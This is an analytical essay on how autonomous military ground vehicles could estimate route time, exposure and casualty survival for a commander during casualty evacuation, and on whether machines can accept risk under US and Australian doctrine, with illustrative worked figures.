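# How autonomous military vehicles can estimate risk for a commander, and who accepts it

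## What accepting a risk means and what a machine can do towards it

In military risk management, commanders and their staffs identify what could go wrong in an operation, judge how likely and how severe each loss would be, take precautions, and decide whether to go ahead despite the remaining danger. An autonomous vehicle, which plans and drives its own route, could do some of this work because its software needs much of the same information, such as how long a route will take, where the enemy could see the vehicle, and whether the battery will last. The software can present these estimates to a commander as a set of options. It is harder to say whether a machine could also make the final decision, partly because writers use "acceptance" to mean several different things.

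### A casualty and three routes

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) follows one such vehicle through a casualty evacuation. Both the vehicle and the story are fictional. The four researchers, who work in Australia, present the scenario as a guess at where the technology may go, and they made up the figures for illustration.

A team of soldiers comes under fire, and a munition hits an armoured vehicle beside them. One soldier is unconscious and bleeding, and needs surgery at once. The others slow the bleeding behind the burning wreck and send an urgent request for evacuation. Enemy air defences make it too dangerous to send an aircraft, so the commander turns to one of the unit's uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), which have no driver on board. A medic loads the soldier onto the UGV, and the soldier's vital signs begin to stream to the medic's tablet and the UGV's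 console.

The commander gives the UGV a spoken order that states the priorities, some limits and the goal, which is to deliver a soldier to surgical care. The console then displays three routes. The first runs straight across open ground. It is the fastest, but it is also where the enemy can most easily detect the UGV, and it may draw fire onto the rest of the unit. The second leaves the road and runs partly under trees, which hide the UGV from drones, but debris often blocks the way. The third is well concealed but steep and narrow. It is so slow and demanding that the UGV might run out of energy or meet ground it cannot cross.

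For each route, the commander sees the expected time, the probability of exposure and detection, the energy needed, the probability of mechanical failure and the estimated complexity of the mission. The commander checks how much a change of speed would alter the risk of detection, for example, and whether more sensitive sensors would make up for uncertain terrain. The commander then rules out route three, picks route two and orders the UGV to prioritize concealment over speed. Under the order, the UGV must report at once if exposure to detection rises above nominal limits. If a detour adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The UGV repeats the mission back, and the order stands.

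Each of the three routes is a *course of action*, one of the ways a commander could choose to carry out a mission. The *commander's intent* is a short statement of the mission's purpose, method and desired end state. Here, it is roughly to save the soldier, stay hidden and reach the surgeons without much delay. In *mission command*, the superior states the purpose and limits, and the subordinate, here the vehicle, decides how to act. The idea goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. It is now NATO's general philosophy of command, although Hepworth and colleagues note that Western armies differ a good deal in how far they practise it.

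*Risk* combines the probability of a loss with its severity. The risk from a drone spotting the UGV therefore depends on both how likely that is and what would follow, which might be the death of a casualty, damage to the vehicle or little harm at all. Precautions reduce the probability or the severity, and the risk that remains is the *residual risk*. For example, driving under trees makes a drone less likely to see the vehicle. The residual risk is the remaining chance that one sees it, combined with the harm that could follow.

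### Estimating, managing and accepting

Estimating a risk means working out how probable a loss is and how bad it would be. The UGV's software does some of this when it fills in the figures for each route. Managing a risk includes estimating it, as well as finding, reducing and monitoring it. Examples include noticing that the open ground is under observation, planning a path beneath the canopy, and reporting when exposure climbs. A commander can delegate all of this. Accepting a risk means that someone with the authority to do so decides to go ahead despite a known residual risk and to answer for it. In the story, the commander does this by issuing the order. Hepworth and colleagues similarly write that the order shows the commander's willingness to accept the risks of letting the UGV act undirected.

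Good estimates do not settle the decision, because it also depends on how the commander weighs the possible deaths. Suppose, using invented figures, that the open route leaves the casualty a 10% chance of dying and adds a 4% chance that one other soldier dies from the fire it attracts. On the wooded route, the chances are 14% and 1%. If every death counts the same, the open route is slightly better, with 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 expected deaths against 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.15. But if the commander needs every remaining soldier to hold the position and counts a death among them double, the weighted totals are 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 and 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16, and the wooded route is better.

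Both commanders had the same estimates but differ over a weight that no sensor can measure. The commander could give the machine the weight and let it do the arithmetic, but choosing the weight would then be most of the decision. The casualty is unconscious and the soldiers who might come under fire did not choose the route, so somebody else has to accept the risk on their behalf. Armed forces have fairly detailed rules about who that may be.

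### Who holds the authority to accept

The US Army issued its first doctrine on managing risk in 1998. Its manual *Risk Management* (2021), which replaced a 2014 edition, divides the work into five steps.

1. Identify the hazards, meaning conditions that could cause injury, damage or a failed mission. A drone over the open ground is one and a log across the track is another.
2. Assess each hazard. Soldiers rate its probability on a scale of five words, from frequent to unlikely, and its severity on a scale of four, from catastrophic to negligible. A matrix converts each pair into a level of risk: extremely high, high, medium or low.
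3. Develop controls, the Army's word for precautions, then go back to the matrix for the residual level and decide whether to accept it.
4. Implement the controls.
5. Supervise and evaluate, which includes asking afterwards whether the residual levels on the worksheet were correct.

The Army calls the first two steps assessment and the other three management. A staff with time works through all five steps on a standard form, but a commander under fire, like the one in the story, does so mentally or in a few spoken words.

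Suppose a staff officer rated a fatal attack as likely on the open route, occasional on the wooded one and seldom on the concealed one (ratings invented for illustration). A death counts as catastrophic, so the Army's matrix would rate the risk as extremely high on the open route and high on the other two. Even an unlikely fatal attack would be rated a medium risk, so no route where the soldier could be killed can be rated low. The levels separate the options only coarsely, and Gregorian and Yoo (2021) object in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* that such matrices also leave out hazards that nobody can quantify.

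The third step includes both analysis and decision, which the Army separates. Analysts propose controls and recalculate the risk. A commander, a leader or, for some matters, an individual soldier decides whether to accept it. Commanders tell their subordinates the *risk tolerance*, the level of risk they are willing to accept, and subordinates report information about hazards back to them. A subordinate who cannot bring the residual risk within the tolerance may not accept it and must refer the decision to the next level of command. The officer who decides there should have both the authority to approve the risk and the resources to reduce it. The two reporting limits in the evacuation story work in much the same way, with a UGV in the subordinate's place.

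Army commanders may accept even a high risk when they judge that the benefits outweigh the possible losses, but they may not accept unnecessary risk, which contributes nothing meaningful to the mission. When soldiers use the matrix, the manual instructs them to give competence, experience and past lessons more weight than "any set of alphanumeric codes." That instruction would still apply if software supplied better codes.

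Commanders publish policies that set who may approve which risks; the manual does not assign each level of risk to one rank across the Army. U.S. Army Europe's *AE Pam 385-15-6* (2019), for instance, has a section on determining the right authority. Units may well fall short of these rules in practice. A contributor to a U.S. Army website concluded that the process "is not working effectively" when units plan operations, and suspected either a single point of failure in the organisation or poor education about the method. A machine that took over the estimating would become part of a system that people already apply unevenly.

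A different group of officials accepts the risks that come with the equipment. The US Department of Defense assesses these risks under MIL-STD-882E, a standard for finding hazards in military hardware and software and removing or reducing them. The active version, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), includes a first set of changes from September of that year. It too rates risks by combining probability with severity. The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017), a bulletin that applies the standard to aircraft, defines the probability levels numerically, per flying hour or per sortie.

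| Probability per flying hour or sortie | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 1,000 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 100,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
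| Improbable: below 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Catastrophic covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. Negligible covers minor injuries and losses below $100,000.

Under the standard, the Department's acquisition instructions determine who may accept each level of risk, and the bulletin lists these people beside the matrix. The programme manager can accept a medium risk. A serious risk goes to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the component acquisition executive, who is responsible for buying equipment across a whole service. Low risks are handled under local direction. The Air Force does not authorise any flight until someone has accepted each risk.

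These officials also need to know how often people will run the risk. The bulletin gives the example of a fault that would destroy an aircraft with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per flying hour. Over a test programme of 100 hours, the chance of losing an aircraft is about 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. A fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year should expect to lose one aircraft every year, although the fault has the same place in the matrix in both cases. Similarly, an official who approves a fleet of evacuation vehicles with a weak axle would accept the risk for thousands of trips, while a commander would accept it for one.

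According to slides from the US defence industry association NDIA, the Department has required since March 2007 that someone accept a risk before any people or equipment are exposed to it. Acceptance can no longer wait until every precaution is complete, and the standard then dropped "residual mishap risk", its older term for the risk that remains at that point. The requirement seems likely to last. A presentation at NDIA (2023) reported that a working group considered 31 outside standards as possible replacements for MIL-STD-882E and made formal risk acceptance one of the ten elements that any replacement must have. A later NDIA presentation identified 62 gaps in the existing standard and described plans for review meetings in 2024 that might lead to a new edition, 882F.

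Two distinctions help separate the risks that engineers sign for from those the commander signs for. The first is between accidents and enemy action. The safety standard covers mishaps, which it defines as events that cause *unintentional* death, injury or damage. That includes a broken axle but, on a plain reading, not an enemy drone attack. The Army's manual covers both threats and accidents, partly so that a commander can weigh them together. The second distinction, from the U.S. Air Force bulletin, is whether equipment is used within its design limits. Programme officials accept the risks of use within those limits. When a vital mission forces a crew to exceed them, the risk passes to the operator's own process, and if that keeps happening somebody must reassess the aircraft. A UGV on the steep third route, close to the limit of what it can climb, could be within its design limits or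 beyond them.

Australia also gives commanders the authority to accept risk. Its 2024 doctrine, quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, lists five elements of command: responsibility, authority and accountability, which a commander has, and deciding and leading, which a commander does. Control is narrower, an authority over part of what subordinate organisations do. Risk acceptance is one of the Australian principles of mission command, and the duty falls on commanders, who must consider the risk of acting and of not acting. The quoted passages are philosophy, so they can't be compared with the American rules on ranks or signature levels. Hepworth and colleagues do compare lists of principles, and find risk acceptance in the Australian, American and Canadian ones but not in those of NATO, Britain or New Zealand. This difference probably reflects how the lists are drafted more than who takes risks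 in Britain.

### The claim that risk acceptance suits machines

In May 2020 Robert Bunker, who taught at the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, examined how far armed robots could work under mission command. He is sceptical in his opening paragraphs, which appear in Small Wars Journal's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020). He writes that mission command is meant only for humans commanding humans, and that machines feel neither fear nor comradeship and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice. His publisher, the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), reported that he wanted a full review of the subject and asked whether machines could ever be fully trusted with decisions that humans used to make.

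Bunker then judged whether each of seven principles of mission command could apply to a machine. The Croatian officer Mladen Viher (2020) gives the reasons for these judgements in a review. Mutual trust cannot apply, because it is emotional and grows out of shared experience. Shared understanding can apply in a logical sense but not a moral one. A machine can only partly imitate following intent, following orders and exercising disciplined initiative (acting on one's own judgement within the commander's intent), and only where the problem has a clear mathematical form. Competence and risk acceptance carry over fully, because an algorithm can apply them and neither depends on emotion.

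Hepworth and colleagues revisited six of the seven, citing advances in AI since Bunker wrote, and upgraded four.

| Principle | Bunker's verdict for machines | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
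| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |

The upgrades depend heavily on the evacuation story. The UGV has a working model of the mission because the story was written that way, so its success on the road is not evidence that a real vehicle would do the same. The story is useful for showing what the principles would require of a machine. There was no verdict on risk acceptance for the story to change, so the reasoning matters more there.

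According to Viher, Bunker reasons that accepting a risk can be the result of a mathematical calculation of possible outcomes. This is a good reason to let a machine calculate outcomes, but it doesn't establish who has the authority to act on the result or who answers for it. Alongside the seven principles, Bunker assessed seven personal qualities that go with mission command, and he allowed machines only competence and communication. Courage was among the five he refused them. If accepting a risk on a battlefield takes courage, as soldiers generally suppose, this verdict is hard to reconcile with his verdict on risk acceptance. The two are consistent if "risk acceptance" meant only the calculation.

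The 2026 paper gives two reasons why machines suit risk acceptance. The first is that machines can quantify risk and determine a course of action to carry out. Quantifying risk is estimating it. Determining a course of action goes further because it includes a choice, but in the paper's story the UGV offers three routes and the commander chooses one. The second reason comes late in the paper, which repeats the claim and explains that clear options and risk profiles enabled the commander "to make informed decisions" and to delegate the management to the UGV. This describes the story accurately, but it counts against the claim, because the commander accepts the risk and the machine estimates and manages it.

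The wording of the Australian principle may explain this. In the paper's summary of the doctrine, risk acceptance "promotes the management of accepted risk", along with initiative and decisive action. Managing an *accepted* risk presupposes that someone has accepted it. A subordinate who follows that principle well keeps working despite a danger the commander has already approved, without freezing or repeatedly asking permission. A UGV might do that very well, and it would score a "yes" on the principle without having accepted any risk as the American rules define acceptance.

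Hepworth and colleagues also write of commanders "allocating" risk to a machine. Sending a UGV in place of a team of stretcher-bearers moves danger from people to equipment, which is a large part of the vehicle's appeal, although the casualty on board stays exposed. Humans still have to answer for the outcome, and Hepworth and colleagues want to keep it that way. Their slogan is "human command, AI-supported control", and they say that humans remain accountable throughout.

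The opposing view has some support, however, because the U.S. Army does not reserve every risk decision for commanders. Its manual states that individuals and small groups must sometimes make risk decisions within the context of their orders. A private who crosses a road on the way to an objective takes a small risk within the tolerance without asking anyone. Software can make the same comparison, proceeding when the estimate is under the limit and reporting when it is over, and the commander's two reporting limits give the UGV that latitude. If acceptance means only proceeding under a limit that someone else has set, machines can accept risks, and Bunker and the 2026 paper are right. But a superior can call the private to account for crossing the road carelessly, and nobody can do that to the vehicle. The disagreement is therefore about whether answering for a decision is part of accepting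 a risk or something that institutions add afterwards. The signature rules treat it as part of acceptance, since a programme manager may not accept a high risk even with the better calculation of it.

Other American military writers from the same period keep the decision with people. Michael (2020), a US Air Force major, took up the same seven principles in the same month as Bunker, in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He was writing about weapons that, once switched on, choose and attack targets without further human action, but he valued the principles because they ensure that the commander remains the ultimate decision-maker. Air University's *Mission Command*, a summary of research on AI decision aids, credits AI with forecasting enemy movements and recommending courses of action, which is close to what the UGV's console does in the story.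 It also lists accepting prudent risk among the tenets that armed forces need to preserve.

Bunker's argument gives some reason to doubt that machines can estimate risk on a battlefield, though everyone in this discussion accepts that they can. He held that machines did well on problems with a clear mathematical form, and Viher cites as proof that computers beat people at chess and Go, and at poker by calculating risk better. Bunker also held that a modern battlefield lacks that form, which is why intent, orders and initiative passed only in part. The same is true of battlefield risk. The rules of poker fix the odds of every card, whereas an enemy who sees vehicles using the wooded track can move a drone there the next morning, which makes yesterday's probability of detection wrong. AI has advanced a great deal since 2020, but faster calculation does not supply missing knowledge of where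 the enemy is. The "yes" for risk acceptance in both assessments depends on the machine having estimates worth using, and neither assessment tests any.

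## Estimating how long each route takes and how exposed it is to the enemy

Travel time is probably the easiest figure on the commander's console to estimate, and the estimate of exposure depends on it. Planning software usually divides the map into small square cells and calculates how long the vehicle needs to cross each one. *ARGUS* (Soares and Grilo, 2025) describes a planner of this kind for military UGVs, with cells 25 metres wide. For each cell, the software looks up the ground cover and slope, then uses a table for the particular vehicle to find the speed it can maintain there. The crossing time is the distance divided by that speed, so a UGV needs 6 seconds to cross a cell at 15 km/h and 18 seconds at 5 km/h. The software rules out moves between cells that are blocked by an obstacle and adds up the times along each possible route.

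The sum is a single number, but real journey times vary around it and are mostly longer. A vehicle can't exceed its top speed, but mud, a fallen tree or a lost radio link can multiply the time it needs. To allow for this, a planner can give each cell a range of speeds, add possible delays with their probabilities, and simulate the trip thousands of times. In an invented example, the wooded route takes 40 minutes in 80% of the simulated trips, 55 minutes in 15% because of debris, and 95 minutes in 5% because the UGV has to back out and go round. The mean is 45 minutes, although no trip takes exactly that long and 5% take more than twice as long.

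Delays on real missions can be much larger. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that Ukrainian UGVs typically drive at up to 15 km/h. At that speed, a 24 km round trip would take 1 hour and 36 minutes. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took about 12 hours to cover that distance and fetch one casualty, who survived. On the way, the robot lost contact for a time and was hit by a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small attack drone that a pilot steers through its camera.

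### What delay costs a casualty

The idea of a "golden hour" for badly wounded people comes from R. Adams Cowley, the founder of a trauma centre in Baltimore, who wrote in 1975 that the first hour after injury largely determines the chances of survival. According to *Association between Time to Emergent Surgery and Outcomes in Trauma Patients*, a ten-year study at several hospitals, Cowley had no data behind the claim. The US military adopted the standard anyway, and in 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that casualties reach a treatment facility within 60 minutes of the request for evacuation.

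Better evidence came later from *The Golden Hour of Casualty Care* (Shackelford, Del Junco and colleagues, 2023), which studied 5,269 US casualties from Iraq and Afghanistan who were still alive when evacuation was first requested. Of the 728 who died within 30 days, 68% died within an hour of injury and 90% within four hours. After adjustment for age, year and severity, casualties who reached a surgical team within an hour died in the first day at about a third of the rate of those who arrived later. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 14% to 82% of the later group's rate.

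The benefit of faster evacuation seems to depend heavily on the wound. *Impact of prehospital medical evacuation (MEDEVAC) transport time on combat mortality* (Maddry, Perez and colleagues, 2018) covers 669 seriously injured Americans evacuated in Afghanistan, with a median transport time of 36 minutes. Survival fell with longer transport among the 72 who had lost a limb and also had an injury inside the torso, where medics cannot stop bleeding by pressing on the wound. Survival showed no such trend among the 104 who had lost a limb without a torso injury, probably because medics had tourniquets, or among the other 493. The numbers are small for the longest transports, and the torso group's 16.7% mortality after more than an hour is one death among six patients.

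It is also hard to separate the effects of delay and severity in studies like these, because crews hurry the worst cases. In the data of Maddry and colleagues, patients who travelled for more than an hour left hospital sooner than those who arrived within 30 minutes, even after adjustment for an injury score. Longer journeys don't heal patients, so the score presumably missed part of what the crews could see, and the comparison may understate the benefit of speed. A similar bias could have affected the large civilian studies that *Is There A Golden Hour in Combat Casualty Evacuation?* describes, which found no relation between extra time before hospital and mortality. Civilians also seldom suffer blast wounds. A planner that used one survival curve for everybody would overstate the urgency for a soldier with a well-placed tourniquet and understate it for one bleeding into the chest.

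For the worked example, suppose the casualty's chance of surviving the wound for *t* more minutes is exp(−*t*/240), a constant risk of death of about 0.4% per minute. If the open route takes 30 minutes, the wooded route 45 and the concealed route 75, the casualty's chance of surviving the wound until arrival is 88.2%, 82.9% and 73.2% respectively. All these figures are invented. Halving the 240, for a wound that kills faster, would widen the survival gap between the open and concealed routes from 15 percentage points to 24.

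Real deaths come earlier than this curve predicts. The curve places 35% of the deaths in the first four hours within the first hour, compared with about three-quarters in the figures of Shackelford and colleagues. This is probably because the people with the worst wounds die first, leaving a group at lower risk. A constant rate may therefore be too pessimistic for a casualty who has already survived for some time.

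How much the rare long trips matter also depends on the shape of the curve. Averaged over the three possible durations of the wooded route, survival on this smooth curve is 83.0%, almost the same as the 82.9% for a trip that always takes 45 minutes. Long trips matter more when there is a deadline. If the casualty has only enough blood for an hour of transfusion on the way to surgery, the 5% of trips that take 95 minutes could be fatal, even though the mean is 45 minutes. The commander therefore needs to know the chance of missing the deadline, which the mean doesn't show. Long trips also tend to happen because the vehicle has stopped, possibly in view of the enemy.

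In Ukraine, the drive is often a small part of the delay in evacuating wounded soldiers. *pREBOA Abroad* (Akrish, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) calls it unrealistic to expect control of severe bleeding within an hour there. According to The Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine's drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive*, vehicles can often get no closer than 10 to 20 km to the most forward positions, and the wounded wait for hours or days, sometimes for more than a month. The leader of a UGV team told the newspaper that evacuation by robot takes from about an hour to a full day, and sometimes several attempts. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground drone takes direct FPV hit* reported a six-hour mission through mud to collect two soldiers from separate positions. In an extreme case from Bidochko, Ukrainian forces lost six robots trying to reach a soldier trapped for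 33 days, before a seventh brought him back alive on a 64 km mission.

Stories of wounded soldiers who survived for weeks leave out those who died before reaching a doctor, so they don't show that waiting is safe. One medic told The Kyiv Independent that an estimated 80% of the soldiers whom timely evacuation might have saved died at the front. That is one person's impression, but it is consistent with a battalion chief medical officer's account that most soldiers who reach the stabilisation point, the makeshift hospital behind the front, have only light injuries.

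A casualty who arrives late can also lose a limb. *Early Anti-Rhabdomyolysis Infusion Therapy Before Tourniquet Release* cites a study of 2,496 casualties whose tourniquets stayed on for 50 to 380 minutes. A tourniquet that stays on too long can cause damage called tourniquet syndrome. Ukraine's chief military surgeon, Kostiantyn Humeniuk, says in CEPA's *Combat Medicine* that up to 85% of patients diagnosed with it needed an amputation. A console that showed only the chance of survival would leave out the risk of losing a limb.

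### From being seen to being lost

Exposure is the time a vehicle spends where the enemy could detect or attack it, weighted by how dangerous each place is. To estimate it, software can start from a *visibility map*. The software draws a straight line from each suspected enemy position to each cell on an elevation map. If a hill or building blocks the line, an observer at that position can't see the cell. These maps work best against observers on the ground. A drone can fly over a hill, so against drones the vehicle mainly needs something overhead, such as a tree canopy.

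An observer with a clear view may still miss the vehicle, and detection models estimate how likely that is. The one in ARGUS uses distance alone and takes its shape from radar theory. It needs a maximum range *R*, a fraction φ of that range within which detection is certain, and an exponent *p* that sets how quickly detection falls off. Between the two distances, the probability of detection at distance *d* is:

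P(*d*) = [1 − ((*d* − φ*R*)/(*R* − φ*R*))²]^*p*

Suppose a sensor has a range of 1,000 metres, detects everything within 300 metres and has an exponent of 1. A UGV 650 metres away is halfway between the limits, so the probability of detection is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The model doesn't yet account for visibility, which Soares and Grilo list among the things they still need to add. Unless somebody adjusts the inputs by hand, a vehicle behind a hill gets the same probability as one on the crest at the same distance.

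Detection also does not always lead to a loss. The enemy must have a weapon within reach and decide to use it, the weapon must hit, and the hit must stop the vehicle. Suppose in the open the enemy detects the UGV at a rate of 0.06 per minute, attacks after half of the detections, hits with 80% of the attacks and disables the vehicle with half of the hits. The rate of loss is then 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.012 per minute. The last factor can make a real difference. For example, the robot on the six-hour mission through mud took a direct hit from an FPV drone and still delivered both soldiers.

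Multiplying these steps together assumes that each detection leads to at most one attack and that the danger then returns to normal. In practice, a drone pilot who has found a target can follow it and call in others. A model based on lines of sight would also miss the danger from intercepted radio traffic. A Ukrainian medic told The Kyiv Independent that Russian troops listen to the radio and send a swarm of drones as soon as they hear the word "evacuation".

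### Survival along a route

The rate of 0.012 per minute is a *hazard rate*, the chance of a loss per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Multiplying it by the length of the trip overstates the chance of a loss, because the risk in the tenth minute, for example, applies only to vehicles that survived the first nine. Multiplying would give 36% for a 30-minute trip and an impossible 108% for a 90-minute one.

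The correct calculation multiplies survival probabilities. The UGV survives one minute in the open with probability 1 − 0.012 = 0.988, and 30 such minutes with probability 0.988³⁰, or 69.6%. With shorter and shorter steps, the product approaches an exponential:

survival = exp(−sum of hazard rate × time)

This gives exp(−0.36) = 69.8% for the 30 minutes. The sum inside the brackets is the exposure, and the formula also works when the hazard rate changes along the route.

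Suppose the hazard rate of loss to the enemy is 0.012 per minute in the open, 0.004 under partial cover and 0.001 on concealed ground. The three routes then compare as follows (all figures are invented for illustration).

| Route | Minutes on each kind of ground | Exposure | Loss to the enemy | Survival of the wound until arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 30 open | 0.36 | 30.2% | 88.2% |
| Wooded | 10 open, 35 partly covered | 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.26 | 22.9% | 82.9% |
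| Concealed | 5 open, 70 concealed | 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.13 | 12.2% | 73.2% |

The two columns of results rank the routes in opposite orders. Exposure also builds up faster in the open. On the wooded route, the 10 minutes in the open add nearly as much as the 35 under the trees, and on the concealed route, 5 minutes in the open add almost half the total. A detour around one clearing could therefore reduce exposure more than a better path through the rest of the wood.

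Delays also add to exposure. If the wooded trip takes 95 minutes instead of 45 and the UGV spends the extra 50 under the trees, its chance of loss rises from 22.9% to 36.9%. If it spends them stuck in the open, the chance rises to 57.7%. The risk therefore depends on where the vehicle is likely to get stuck, as well as how likely it is to get stuck.

Finding the hazard rates is harder than doing the arithmetic. The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine* cites a Ukrainian company commander who said his unit had lost two UGVs in its last 60 missions, one of them to an FPV drone. A deputy battalion commander in another brigade told The Kyiv Independent that UGVs fail to reach the positions four times out of five. If both kinds of mission involve an hour in danger, which is a guess, one loss to the enemy in 60 missions gives a hazard rate of about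 0.0003 per minute, and four failures in five give about 0.027, almost a hundred times as much. Difficult ground caused some of the second brigade's failures, so the true gap is smaller, but a rate from one sector could be badly wrong in another. Units avoid driving UGVs in daylight, when drones find them easily, so a commander may be able to lower the hazard rate by waiting for night, though a casualty may not survive the wait.

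### Planners that search for a route

Once every cell has a risk, a computer can look for the safest route among millions. The usual search algorithms add up the costs along each path to find the lowest total, but survival probabilities have to be multiplied. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, planners give each cell a cost of −log(1 − risk). The path with the lowest total cost is then also the one with the highest probability of survival. For example, if two cells carry risks of 10% and 20%, the vehicle survives both with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Their costs are 0.105 and 0.223, which add up to 0.328, and exp(−0.328) is 0.72.

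ARGUS uses the terrain map, intelligence on where threats might be and how far they can detect, and the commander's priorities. It multiplies the probability of detection in each map cell by a factor for the consequences, and treats the result as the chance of losing the vehicle there. The commander can ask for a weighted balance of time and risk, the fastest route that avoids every cell above a risk limit, or the safest route within a time limit. Soares and Grilo tried these modes on a map of a 30 km² military training area at Santa Margarida in Portugal. To protect a formation 300 metres wide, the software gave each cell the highest risk found anywhere across that width, so the results are pessimistic for a single vehicle.

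| Instruction to ARGUS | Distance | Time | Reported survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider only speed | 4.45 km | 19 min 44 s | 0.00% |
| Fastest, with risk up to 0.50 in any cell | 6.62 km | 24 min 3 s | 0.04% |
| Safest within 30 minutes | 6.62 km | 29 min 59 s | 2.29% |
| Safest within 40 minutes | 8.64 km | 39 min 59 s | 12.06% |
| Consider only risk | 13.17 km | 132 min 41 s | 36.27% |

With a stricter limit of 0.15 per cell, no direct route qualified, so the software chose the same 13 km detour as when it planned routes by risk alone.

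The survival figures are useful for ranking the routes but shouldn't be read as probabilities. For the 13 km detour, Soares and Grilo report a total log-risk of 20.28. By their formula, survival would be exp(−20.28), or less than two in a billion. The reported 36.3% equals exp(−20.28/20), and the other results fit the same division by 20, which Soares and Grilo do not explain. Dividing by a constant keeps the routes in the same order but changes how much safer one appears than another, so the apparent fivefold gain in survival from ten extra minutes depends on the choice of 20.

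A second difficulty in getting a probability from ARGUS is that it assigns risk to each cell, not to each minute. A UGV gets the same risk for a cell whether it crosses quickly, crosses slowly or gets stuck there for an hour. The total also depends on the size of the cells. If every cell carries a 1% risk regardless of its size, a one-kilometre path has a survival probability of 67% with 25-metre cells but 45% with 12.5-metre cells. Multiplying a hazard rate by time avoids both problems.

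The researchers also tested ARGUS with new threats that appear halfway through a mission. ARGUS recalculates only the part of the route near the danger. In the mission with a 30-minute limit, the recalculation reduced the log-risk by 30% but lengthened the trip from 30 minutes to 45. The commander can limit the extra time a detour takes. During a Portuguese army exercise in 2025, the team loaded an ARGUS route into the control software of a real UGV. This showed that the two programs could work together, but Soares and Grilo report no comparison of predicted and actual travel times or detections.

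Finding the safest route within a time limit is the hardest of these searches, because the computer has to store many half-finished routes, some quicker and some safer. A companion paper, *APULSE* (Soares and Grilo, 2025), presents an algorithm for this search. It first works backwards from the destination to find the least time and the least risk needed to reach it from each cell. It then extends routes from the start, most promising first, and abandons any that could no longer arrive in time or could not be safer than a complete route it has already found. It also divides time into short slices and keeps only the least risky route that reaches a given cell in a given slice.

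On the same training area, now represented as a network of 46,655 points, APULSE took 1 to 50 seconds to plan the longest journey, depending on how loose the time limit was. An established competitor needed 45 to 60 seconds, and two others did not finish within ten minutes. The competitors were faster on the smallest problem, and two were also faster on a medium-sized one when the time limit was loose. APULSE found the best possible route in 25 of 26 tests and missed it by 0.0025% in the other. It is fast enough that a commander could ask how much safer the trip would be with ten more minutes and get an answer in time to use it. The tests took the risk map as given.

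*UGV-Conditioned Multi-UAV Informative Planning on a Shared Exposure Belief* (Oerlemans, Shi and Popović, 2026) uses hazard rates per second instead. Its planner looks for the route that minimises T + βE, where T is travel time, E is exposure, and β is the number of extra seconds worth spending to avoid one unit of exposure. Drones scout ahead of the UGV, concentrating on dangerous or poorly known ground near its current route, and the planner recalculates the route whenever they find a threat.

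The researchers set β at 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. In the worked example, the wooded route takes 15 minutes longer than the open one and reduces exposure by 0.10, so it is worth taking only if β is above 150 minutes. With β at 33 minutes, the UGV would carry the casualty across the open. β is a matter of judgement, like the weight a commander gives to each possible death.

Away from known threats, their settings make the typical hazard rate in forest a fifth of the rate on a road, but the UGV drives through forest at only 15% of its road speed. Each metre of forest therefore adds about a third more exposure than a metre of road. Cover reduces exposure only when it lowers the hazard rate by a larger factor than it slows the vehicle. The concealed route in the worked example meets this condition, because its hazard rate is a twelfth of that in the open and the trip takes only two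 and a half times as long.

Oerlemans and colleagues ran 100 simulated missions on a 5 by 5 km map with ten hidden threat zones, at least three of them on the UGV's first route. Their planner reduced exposure by 38% compared with one that had the same three drones and avoided the threats the drones found, but did not estimate hazard rates. The simulation favored the new planner because the drones' observations contained no errors and the hazard rates came from the same table of terrain types that the planner started with. The team reports that adding sensor noise, missed detections and communication delays worsened the results but left the ranking of the methods largely unchanged.

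In the tests with a single drone, surveying the whole map before the UGV set off almost eliminated the exposure due to threat zones. But the survey took 54 minutes, longer than the whole trip by the wooded route in the worked example, and that delay is especially relevant to a casualty.

### Where the enemy might be

All these calculations depend on enemy positions, which the commander rarely knows. ARGUS therefore gives each threat a probability of being in each cell. Suppose a drone team has a 0.6 probability of being at a farm and a 0.4 probability of being at a quarry. On a certain stretch of the route, it would detect the UGV with probability 0.9 from the farm and 0.1 from the quarry. The probability of detection on that stretch is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. For several threats, the software multiplies the probabilities that each one fails to detect the vehicle, then subtracts the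 product from one to get the probability that at least one detects it.

The averaging creates an error when the software combines cells along the route. The stretches near the farm are all dangerous if the team is there and none are if it isn't, but the software treats the danger in each cell as independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the enemy is watching a route, with a 60% chance of loss if so and none otherwise. The true chance of loss is 30%, but a planner that averages the two hazard rates gets 37%. This overstates the risk, and does so more for routes about which less is known, so it could lead a planner to choose the wrong route. A planner can avoid the error by calculating survival separately for each possible arrangement of the enemy and averaging at the end, which takes more computing.

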